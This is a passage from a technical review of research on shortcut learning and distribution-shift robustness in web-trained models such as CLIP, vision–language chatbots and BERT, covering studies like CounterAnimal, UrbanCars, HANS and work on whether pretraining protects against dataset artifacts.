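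The main disagreement is about the loss function. Feuer and colleagues found that classifiers trained on matched labels were sometimes more robust than CLIP models on LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on YFCC. Fang and colleagues' classifier had been as robust as CLIP on YFCC, but it had first learned from all 15 million pictures without labels, which may explain the different result. Feuer and colleagues also warn that trends among weak models may not continue among strong ones when the loss function changes. That is a fair criticism of a comparison between two models that score below 40% on ImageNet. It applies less to Nguyen and colleagues, who compared CLIP models only with each other and cite evidence that small ones follow the same trend line as OpenAI's.

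Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, study robustness to class imbalance, where some categories have far more training images than others. Web datasets are extremely unbalanced. An ordinary classifier trained on such data predicts the common categories too often, but CLIP does this much less. This is partly because CLIP compares each image only with the captions in the same training batch. In one example, a batch of 1,024 images included only about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a rare category was not compared with every common one. Wen and colleagues similarly reduced an ordinary classifier's bias by training it on a random subset of the categories at each step. More descriptive captions also reduced CLIP's bias.

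CLIP's training method weakens a dataset artifact but doesn't remove it from the data. People post more pictures of some categories than others, and CLIP depends on these frequencies less than a classifier does. However, Wen and colleagues found that the extreme imbalance of web data made the problem worse to begin with. They accept that the diversity of the training data explains CLIP's robustness to distribution shift.

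The 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues cites *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) for the view that rich captions contribute to robustness against distribution shift. This view is compatible with the results on ImageNet-Captions if the quality of the text matters, because better captions might have had more effect. The titles in that dataset come from Flickr users, who write them for their friends, and one picture of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER".

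*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) finds that captions have other benefits. They help image networks distinguish fine categories and help vision–language models read text in pictures. Two changes meant to improve on CLIP's use of language, a different loss function and a large pretrained language model as the text network, slightly lowered average accuracy on a benchmark for vision–language models. These results concern accuracy on particular tasks, so they don't change Fang and colleagues' conclusion about distribution shift.

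### Wider coverage or fewer artifacts

Wider coverage explains most of CLIP's robustness to sketches and other renditions. Photographs let a model recognise a dog partly by its fur, a cue that fails on a line drawing. The version of CLIP trained on 57 million photographs did not cope well with drawings and improved only when the training data included them, so even that many photographs had not taught it to rely on shape instead. Web data made CLIP less dependent on fur by supplying many images without it, as the dilution argument predicts. But this works only for kinds of image that people post in large numbers and that developers' filters keep.

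Coverage may also explain the results on photographs, since 57 million pictures from the web show objects from more angles and in more places than ImageNet does. But CLIP's advantage there could also come from not having learned ImageNet's artifacts. A model trained on ImageNet learns the quirks of how ImageNet's creators chose pictures, and it loses accuracy on ImageNetV2 if those quirks are slightly different. A model trained on YFCC doesn't lose accuracy this way because it never learned those quirks. Shi and colleagues found that it looks less robust than an ImageNet model when the baseline test comes from YFCC, which suggests that it has learned YFCC's quirks instead.

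On this reading, CLIP is free of many of ImageNet's artifacts but not of artifacts in general. All the shifted tests here are variants of ImageNet, and their creators were looking for weaknesses in ImageNet models. A model could do well on every one of them and still depend on a pattern peculiar to web photographs. Finding such a dependence requires tests that start from patterns in the web data, as CounterAnimal does with backgrounds in animal photographs.

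## Shortcuts that web-trained vision models learn

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a CLIP model to select photographs for a new test, aiming to find shortcuts that tests built around ImageNet models would miss. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, shows each animal against two kinds of background, one where that model usually recognised the animal and one where it succeeded much less often.

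### Animals against unusual backgrounds

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share records of wild plants and animals. Wang and colleagues searched it for animals among ImageNet's 1,000 categories and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They discarded pictures that were mislabelled or damaged, that fitted more than one category, or that showed the animal partly hidden or too small. They then labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.

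Next, they had a small CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION images, label each photograph with one of the 1,000 ImageNet names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

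The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees, and for dung beetles, it fell from 56.92% on earth to 17.02% on a person's hand. Average accuracy across all 45 animals was 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones.

CLIP's training method offers no automatic protection against such errors. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two kinds of animal, in which each image and its caption reflect one signal from the animal and another from the background. The animal signal has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of σ₁. The background signal has an average strength of m and a standard deviation of σ₂, and it matches the animal in a proportion p of the training pairs. They prove that if the background signal is strong, less noisy than the animal signal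 and almost always a match, the trained model's error rate on images with a mismatched background is at least

Φ( (2mp − σ₁² − 2) / √[(1 + σ₁²)²σ₁² + (2mp − 1)²σ₂²] ),

minus a small term that disappears as the dataset grows. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With m = 2, σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.5 and p very close to 1, the model gets at least 66% of the mismatched images wrong, and at least 98% of the matched images right. More data of the same kind would not lower the 66%. Few real animals have such predictable backgrounds, however, so the proof establishes that CLIP can learn this shortcut and says little about how often it does.

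### The choice of the hard photographs

Wang and colleagues chose the hard groups because a CLIP model did badly on them, so that model was bound to show a drop. If a model recognised an animal 60% of the time whatever the background, and there were six backgrounds with 130 photographs each, its accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds would still differ by about 11 points by chance. The average drop of 30 points is too large for chance to explain, but the way the groups were chosen probably inflated it.

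CLIP models that played no part in the selection give a fairer estimate of the drop. Two models with the same architecture as the selecting model had similar drops in accuracy: 23.5 points for the one OpenAI trained on its private web data, and 24.2 points for the one trained on two billion LAION images. OpenAI's model did worse on the hard group for 43 of the 45 animals. When Wang and colleagues replaced their selection prompt with OpenAI's prompts, the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 points to 23.5, while the other two models' drops shrank by only 3 to 4 points. Some of the original 30-point drop was therefore specific to that combination of model and prompt.

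However, all these models were tested on the same photographs, and some of the hard ones may be difficult for any model. An animal's pose often changes with its background. The hard photographs of flamingos show them against the sky, where they are probably flying, and the easy ones show them on water. If pose is the problem, models trained on ImageNet should also do worse on the hard photographs, and they do, by 7.7 to 20.3 points.

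Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. The advantage looks large between models of the same architecture, but it is much smaller between models with about the same accuracy on the easy groups, which is the comparison that effective robustness requires. In the model names below, B and L stand for base and large, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches that the network divides an image into. DFN-2B is a web dataset whose developers trained a network to pick out good image-caption pairs.

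| Model and training data | Easy groups | Hard groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

The CLIP models score only 2 to 4 points below the ImageNet models on the hard groups. The ImageNet models also had the advantage of training on labelled photographs in exactly these categories and of facing a test that wasn't chosen to expose their weaknesses. A test built from an ImageNet model's failures might well reverse the order. CounterAnimal is therefore weak evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do, but good evidence that it doesn't depend on them much less.

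CLIP's large advantage on sketches does not extend to photos with unusual backgrounds, probably because the web has millions of drawings but few photos of scenes such as polar bears on grass.

### Larger models, larger datasets and filtered data

Wang and colleagues also compared CLIP models trained on different datasets. The table gives the drop from the easy to the hard groups in percentage points and omits the architecture they used to select the photographs.

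| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's private dataset | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the accuracy drop by less than 2 points. Increasing model size helped more, with the drop falling from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest network among models trained on LAION-2B. Accuracy on the easy groups also rose from 73% to 88% across the same models, so part of the improvement comes from generally better recognition.

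Models trained on the filtered datasets did best, although DataComp-1B has only about half as many images as LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to data quality. But DataComp's developers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which could also explain its result. That filter should make a CLIP model behave more like an ImageNet model, which is an advantage on a test that uses ImageNet's categories and that a CLIP model helped to select. The smaller drop may therefore not extend to shortcuts unrelated to ImageNet.

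### Two misleading cues at once

The UrbanCars dataset, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), avoids the problem of pose because its images are composites. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, together with a second object that suggests one of the two settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. If a training method stops a model from using the background, the model can still reduce its training error by relying more on the second object.

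In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models on UrbanCars without further training. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image–caption pairs. The study also used ImageNet, to measure general ability, and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Gender is the misleading cue in CelebA because few of the blond people are men.

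Average accuracy would hide failures on rare combinations such as blond men. Sarridis and colleagues therefore divided each test set by the correct label and the misleading cues, which gives four groups for CelebA and eight for UrbanCars. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / images in g).

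A model that classifies 95% of the images correctly in three groups and 50% in the fourth scores 50%. Random guessing also scores about 50% on both tests, because each has two possible answers.

The main results are rank correlations, which equal 1 if two orderings of the models are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the number of parameters and the score was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. The correlation between training dataset size and the score was 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41, respectively. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

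This seems to contradict CounterAnimal, where larger models did better, but breaking down the UrbanCars results resolves much of the conflict. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the second object was, and 0.16 when both were. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and in that case larger models do better in both studies. Networks that divide the image into smaller patches also do better in both. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars performance by 6.8 points on average, and performance fell in six of seven comparisons.

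The claim that model size makes no difference on UrbanCars is less certain. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their prompts with the 80 templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, while the correlation with dataset size was 0.49. Individual scores also vary widely. Three models from Google's SigLIP2 family, trained on the same data, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4% on UrbanCars in order of size, but their CelebA scores were within about a point of each other.

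Worst-group accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, which may explain some of these jumps. A model that ignores the scenery but answers "urban" too often might recognise 95% of urban cars and 40% of country cars in every setting. Its worst-group accuracy would be 40%, and a model misled by cows and traffic lights could get the same score. Slight changes in prompt wording can produce this bias in a zero-shot test, so a low score alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut.

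### How much curation helps

The correlation with dataset size supports the case for broad data because it persists when both cues mislead. But Sarridis and colleagues also report evidence for the opposing view. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about 2 billion pairs, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap of nearly 25 points to curation alone.

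That claim is too strong, because DFNDR-2B also went through a further step called dataset reinforcement. DFN-2B, which used the same filtering approach without reinforcement, averaged 62.8%, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%. CommonCrawl-2.5B may also have been filtered more than its description suggests, since its models were about as accurate on ImageNet as those trained on an unfiltered pool five times as large. The averages also cover different architectures.

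Results for CommonPool, the raw web data from which developers filtered DataComp, give a clearer picture of what size and filtering do.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
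| DataComp, 1 billion (filtered) | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

UrbanCars scores rose steeply up to a billion images and then stopped rising, while ImageNet and CelebA scores kept improving. Much of the early rise may have little to do with shortcuts, because the models trained on 13 million images recognised almost nothing. This pattern also helps to reconcile the correlation with the CounterAnimal results, where Wang and colleagues found little benefit from more data but compared only datasets with at least 400 million images.

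In datasets of a billion images, filtering raised scores by 28 points on CelebA but not on UrbanCars. In other cases, curated datasets scored lower. Models trained on MetaCLIP-400M, which its developers balanced by topic to imitate OpenAI's dataset, averaged 47.5% on UrbanCars, compared with 60.3% for those trained on LAION-400M. The models differ in size and design, so small differences between these averages mean little. Sarridis and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing seven sets of models that differed only in their training data, and curated and larger datasets still tended to do better.

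Both sides are therefore partly right. Larger datasets are associated with fewer errors on misleading images, as the dilution argument predicts, but errors can stop falling while the model still relies on the shortcut. Past that point, the choice of filter matters more than the number of images, and a filter that helps with one shortcut may not help with another. This is consistent with the modest form of the argument that the web is one more biased dataset, but two tests are limited evidence. Real photographs seldom look like UrbanCars composites, and a model may respond differently to a cow pasted into a scene than to one photographed there.

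### Expectations that are true of the world

Web-trained models also make mistakes because of facts they have learned correctly. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed general-purpose chatbots altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with a fifth leg or the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" The benchmark contains 1,392 images of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

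Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Accuracy at counting legs was 2.12%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised average accuracy by less than 2 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. The background therefore encourages the familiar answer, as it does in CounterAnimal.

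The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models had learned the usual numbers, but not that they can count, because they could have answered from memory. Weak counting is therefore another possible cause of the errors. Web captions rarely give the number of legs or stripes in a picture, so the models may have had few examples to learn counting from. A model that cannot count a dog's legs will still usually be right if it answers four.

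To find out where the information is lost, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that passes the output of an image network to a language model. A simple classifier trained on the image network's output distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the image network detects.

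The test images may themselves contain an artifact, however. An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. A second version of the test used plain rectangles, which avoided this problem. The classifier distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.42% accuracy, but the complete model reached only 65.52%, even though it had no familiar answer to repeat. Poor counting therefore seems to explain some of the failure on animals, and reliance on memory the rest.

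The larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller versions, by 13 and 15 points. The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Grok-4, scored 30.72% and 17.71%. Both date from 2025, and later models may do considerably better.

This failure differs from the use of a dataset artifact because the rule that dogs have four legs holds in any reasonable sample of dogs. Even a perfectly representative dataset would teach it, whereas SNLI's link between negation and contradiction disappears when someone collects the sentences in another way. The model gives this expectation too much weight compared with the image. Suppose that one dog photograph in a million shows a fifth leg, and that what a model detects in a picture is a thousand times more likely if the leg is there than if it isn't. The probability of five legs is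 still only about one in a thousand, so "four" is the sensible answer for a picture drawn at random from the web. It is the wrong answer on this benchmark because the extra leg is in plain view, and a model that used the image well would have far stronger evidence than a thousand to one.

The polar bears in CounterAnimal fall somewhere between these two cases. Polar bears do spend much of their time on snow and ice, but photographers may have exaggerated the link. Checking this would require comparing the pictures in LAION with records of where the bears live. Similarly, pickup trucks are probably more common in the country than in cities. A model that fails to recognise a polar bear on grass has taken a shortcut whether or not the link is exaggerated, but the remedies differ. A more representative sample would correct an exaggeration, but to weaken the model's reliance on a real pattern,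 developers would have to show it exceptions more often than they occur in the world, or change what they train it to do.

Some evidence suggests that changing the training task reduces reliance on shortcuts. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74.36% on the altered animals, while the five much larger commercial models averaged 2.12%.

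## Whether web pretraining protects against artifacts in later training data

A model can learn artifacts from a fine-tuning dataset, such as SNLI's link between negation and contradiction. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that earlier training on billions of images or words mostly does not prevent this, though it does help with inputs unlike anything in the smaller fine-tuning dataset.

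### What fine-tuning overwrites

Their argument starts from logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each label y is 1 or −1, and the classifier answers 1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive. Training begins with weights w₀, which are either random or the result of pretraining, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the sum of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the fine-tuning data. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, for instance because one feature is always zero. Suppose also that this sum has a minimum, which rules out data that some set of weights classifies perfectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, training ends at

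final weights = w* + (the part of w₀ orthogonal to W),

where w* lies in W and depends only on the fine-tuning data.

In the proof, each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. These multiples all lie in W, so training never changes the part of the starting weights orthogonal to W. Within W, the function has a single lowest point, so training reaches the same w* from any start.

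For example, suppose a classifier separates two kinds of animal by shape, tint and lighting. Shape and tint each take the value 1 or −1, and lighting is 0 by day and 1 at night. All the fine-tuning pictures were taken by day. In them, shape matches the label 80% of the time, and a tint left by the camera matches it 90% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right. That gives ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for shape and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for tint.

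| Feature | Pretrained start | Random start | Pretrained, after fine-tuning | Random, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | −0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Tint | 0 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Lighting | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The pretrained classifier did not use tint at first, but after fine-tuning both classifiers go by tint whenever tint and shape disagree. Both therefore score 50% on daytime pictures with random tints, where the pretrained classifier would have scored 80% before fine-tuning. Pretraining makes a difference only on night pictures. If tint still predicts the label there, the pretrained classifier keeps its 90% accuracy. The other classifier gives every night picture the same label, because a starting weight that training left unchanged adds 4 to every sum, more than shape and tint can subtract. Random starting weights are usually much smaller than 4, but training would leave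 a small one unchanged too.

The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because they can change their features during fine-tuning and developers usually stop training before the weights settle. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use it to make predictions to test.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A distribution shift is in-support if every input in the new data could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data. Suppose 90% of the cats in a fine-tuning set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Reversing these proportions is an in-support shift, because the fine-tuning set has some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Going from daytime to night-time photographs is an out-of-support shift if the fine-tuning set has no pictures taken at night.

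Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to make two in-support and two out-of-support shifts. For one in-support shift, they gave half of the training images a tint specific to their category and the other half a random tint, then tested on randomly tinted images. For the other, they made 500 categories much rarer than the remaining 500 in training and reversed the frequencies in the test. For the out-of-support shifts, they trained on ordinary images and tested on either randomly tinted or upside-down ones.

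They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained network on each training set and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the from-scratch trend predicts) on the out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones. In the two tint tests, pretrained models handled random tints well when the fine-tuning data had none, but they lost this advantage when the fine-tuning data made tint a useful cue.

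The same study compared 55 public models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained only on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image–text pairs. Some of the 55 gained substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none gained more than 1.80 percentage points on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

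Real test sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three of them into in-support and out-of-support images. They used a classifier to estimate how common images like each test image were in ImageNet relative to the test set, and they called an image out-of-support if this ratio was below one-fifth. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped far more on the out-of-support images, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. However, the in-support groups contained only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

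ImageNetV2 fits this pattern less well. The classifier placed 8,080 of its 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on those images either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 is harder than ImageNet but not unfamiliar. If so, the classifier was not sorting images by whether their content was unfamiliar. Its estimates imply that it could tell the two datasets apart with over 82% accuracy, although its two groups of ImageNetV2 images look much alike. It may have used superficial traces, as Saleknia and Sabokrou found with classifiers trained to identify which web dataset an image came from.

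### Sixty-four edited portraits

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuning dataset may not need to be large or varied, and a small one is easier to clear of artifacts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. The researchers then took 32 portraits of women and made an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour. The model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate, and it was much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the whole dataset.

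Models trained from scratch on such pairs of original and edited pictures were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more pictures. CLIP was better than these models at applying what it had learned from women to men. A set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and no edited copies also worked, but less well.

CLIP may have had some of this robustness before fine-tuning. The researchers set it up as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", then trained it for 16 passes over the 64 pictures in a single batch, so it received 16 small updates. In the tint experiment, low learning rates also preserved robustness but reduced accuracy. The result is good evidence that a small, clean dataset does less harm than a large, biased one, but weaker evidence that the 64 pictures taught the model to ignore gender.

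Pretraining can also complement methods that target bias. On satellite images, pretraining corrected mostly different errors than retraining the last layer on balanced data did. Combining the two gave the greatest robustness, measured by accuracy in the worst-performing region on images from later years. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large vision–language models on synthetic examples made them better at resisting shortcuts absent from those examples, but lowered their overall performance.

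### Word overlap in inference data

Language researchers had found a similar problem several years earlier. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when it is "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs with this kind of overlap, half of which are not entailments.

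McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it on the crowd-written NLI dataset MNLI. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but far below the chance level of 50% on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, for example from a doctor calling a lawyer to a lawyer calling a doctor. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well whether or not the overlap was misleading, so confusing sentences alone don't explain BERT's errors.

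BERT did well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, so a lack of grammatical information is an unlikely cause. McCoy and colleagues blame MNLI, where 2,158 pairs supported the overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise had a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS. It also learned to handle some kinds of sentence left out of the added pairs, but not others.

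Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by amateurs. On a sentence-similarity test, an older type of network lost over 35% of its performance, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on ten times as much text, improved slightly. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. Larger versions of BERT were no more robust, but more varied pretraining data seemed to help.

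These results do not conflict with HANS, because a change of subject or style can leave an artifact intact. For example, a model could rely on negation in both MNLI's letters and its telephone conversations. According to Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), the advantage also depends on fairly clean fine-tuning data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, they found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones after exposure to noisy data.

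### Learning from a few exceptions

Tu et al. (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that better-pretrained models scored higher on HANS.

| Model fine-tuned on MNLI | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
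| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues traced the gains to exceptions in MNLI, where they counted 727 pairs that had complete overlap but were not entailments. (McCoy and colleagues' lower figure presumably reflects a stricter count.) When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most overlap, about 25,000 pairs or 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models fell to nearly 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from exceptions, but they still needed exceptions in the training data.

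Pretraining does not always help, even when the fine-tuning data contains exceptions to an artifact. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order. The fine-tuning data contained 247 similar exceptions, but the pretrained models scored only between 36.1% and 42.6%, compared with 40.6% for BERT without pretraining. The question pairs are longer and grammatically more complex than those in HANS. Even when trained directly on about 12,000 of them, the models had difficulty reaching 90%, whereas the same number of HANS pairs soon brought them to 100%.

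Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by up to 27 points, which seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule. MNLI contains exceptions to the overlap rule, so the shift to HANS looks in-support. They reply that when exceptions are very rare, the shift is close to out-of-support, and a pretrained model can extrapolate better from the few it sees. Pretraining had similarly given some effective robustness in their experiment where 90% of the training images had their category's tint and 10% had a random one.

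This reply could excuse any failure of the rule unless there is an independent test of what counts as close. One such test is the one-fifth cutoff that they applied to images. The 727 exceptions make up about 0.2% of MNLI, while such pairs make up half of HANS, so they are less than one-hundredth as common in MNLI. By this standard HANS is well out of support, and Tu and colleagues' result fits the rule. But the cutoff would also reclassify the cats and dogs example as out of support. If the two animals are equally common, outdoor cats make up 5% of the original pictures and 45% of the reversed ones, a ratio of one-ninth. The distinction between in and out of support is therefore a matter of degree.

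Whether pretraining helps depends on more than how rare the exceptions are, since it did little for CelebA, where only 2% of the men are blond. It also depends on how difficult the exceptions are, as the paraphrase results show, and on how long the model is trained. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues' findings are best read as a refinement of the rule. Adding exceptions to the fine-tuning data should help a pretrained model more than one without pretraining, provided that the exceptions are not too complicated.

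### Artifacts carried over from pretraining

The theorem also implies that fine-tuning can preserve a harmful weight learned in pretraining. If pretraining had given lighting a weight of 4 in the example above, fine-tuning on daytime pictures would have left that weight unchanged. Salman, Jain and colleagues made this argument earlier, in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), and tested it by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They pretrained a network on the modified dataset, then fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no such squares. Adding the square to a test picture still caused errors, and the number of errors did not clearly depend on how often the square had appeared in pretraining.

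Putting the square on fine-tuning images at random removed the problem when the researchers retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer. Networks also retained biases from natural cues. After pretraining on pictures where dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, one network remained sensitive to people even after full fine-tuning on pictures without people. Another learned from portraits to associate men with old age, and still did so after last-layer training on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

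Salman and colleagues also found biases they had not planted. Networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small object photographs, were sensitive to yellow circles and chain-link patterns, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not. These features predict ImageNet's "tennis ball" and "chainlink fence" categories. These pretraining datasets are far smaller than a web corpus, but the argument does not depend on their size. A shortcut learned from the web can remain in a fine-tuned model if no examples in the new data trigger it.

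Fine-tuning can weaken what a model gained from pretraining while such shortcuts survive. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested image models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose and then declined, even as accuracy on both the original and the shifted tests kept improving. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets produced higher peaks. At the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, one large model had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The theorem would predict this difference, since ImageNetV2 contains little that ImageNet lacks. None of the several methods that Andreassen and colleagues tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy.

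The fine-tuning method may also matter. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six image styles. Six of the methods gave similar robustness to other styles. The exception was retraining only the last layer, which averaged 61%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. These figures do not measure robustness relative to models trained from scratch, so they are compatible with the decline Andreassen and colleagues observed.

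### Tests on larger language models

BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, and a much larger model might have learned enough from the web to resist a biased fine-tuning set. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested this with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data in which a misleading cue was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. When the models were trained on preferred and rejected answers for one instruction-following task, the higher rate lowered the largest model's score from 0.424 to 0.382 and the smallest model's from 0.374 to 0.358, so the largest model stayed ahead but lost more. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning at the 90% rate, the largest model scored 0.314, slightly below the smallest model's 0.338. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that size protects a model.

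*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar result for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger misleading correlations in the fine-tuning data made the models worse at recalling facts and at declining questions about people they had no information on. The harm was as great in larger models as in smaller ones, but this size range is too narrow to establish what happens in frontier models. Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect in fact verification, where a 7-billion-parameter model lost an ability it had shown in zero-shot tests.

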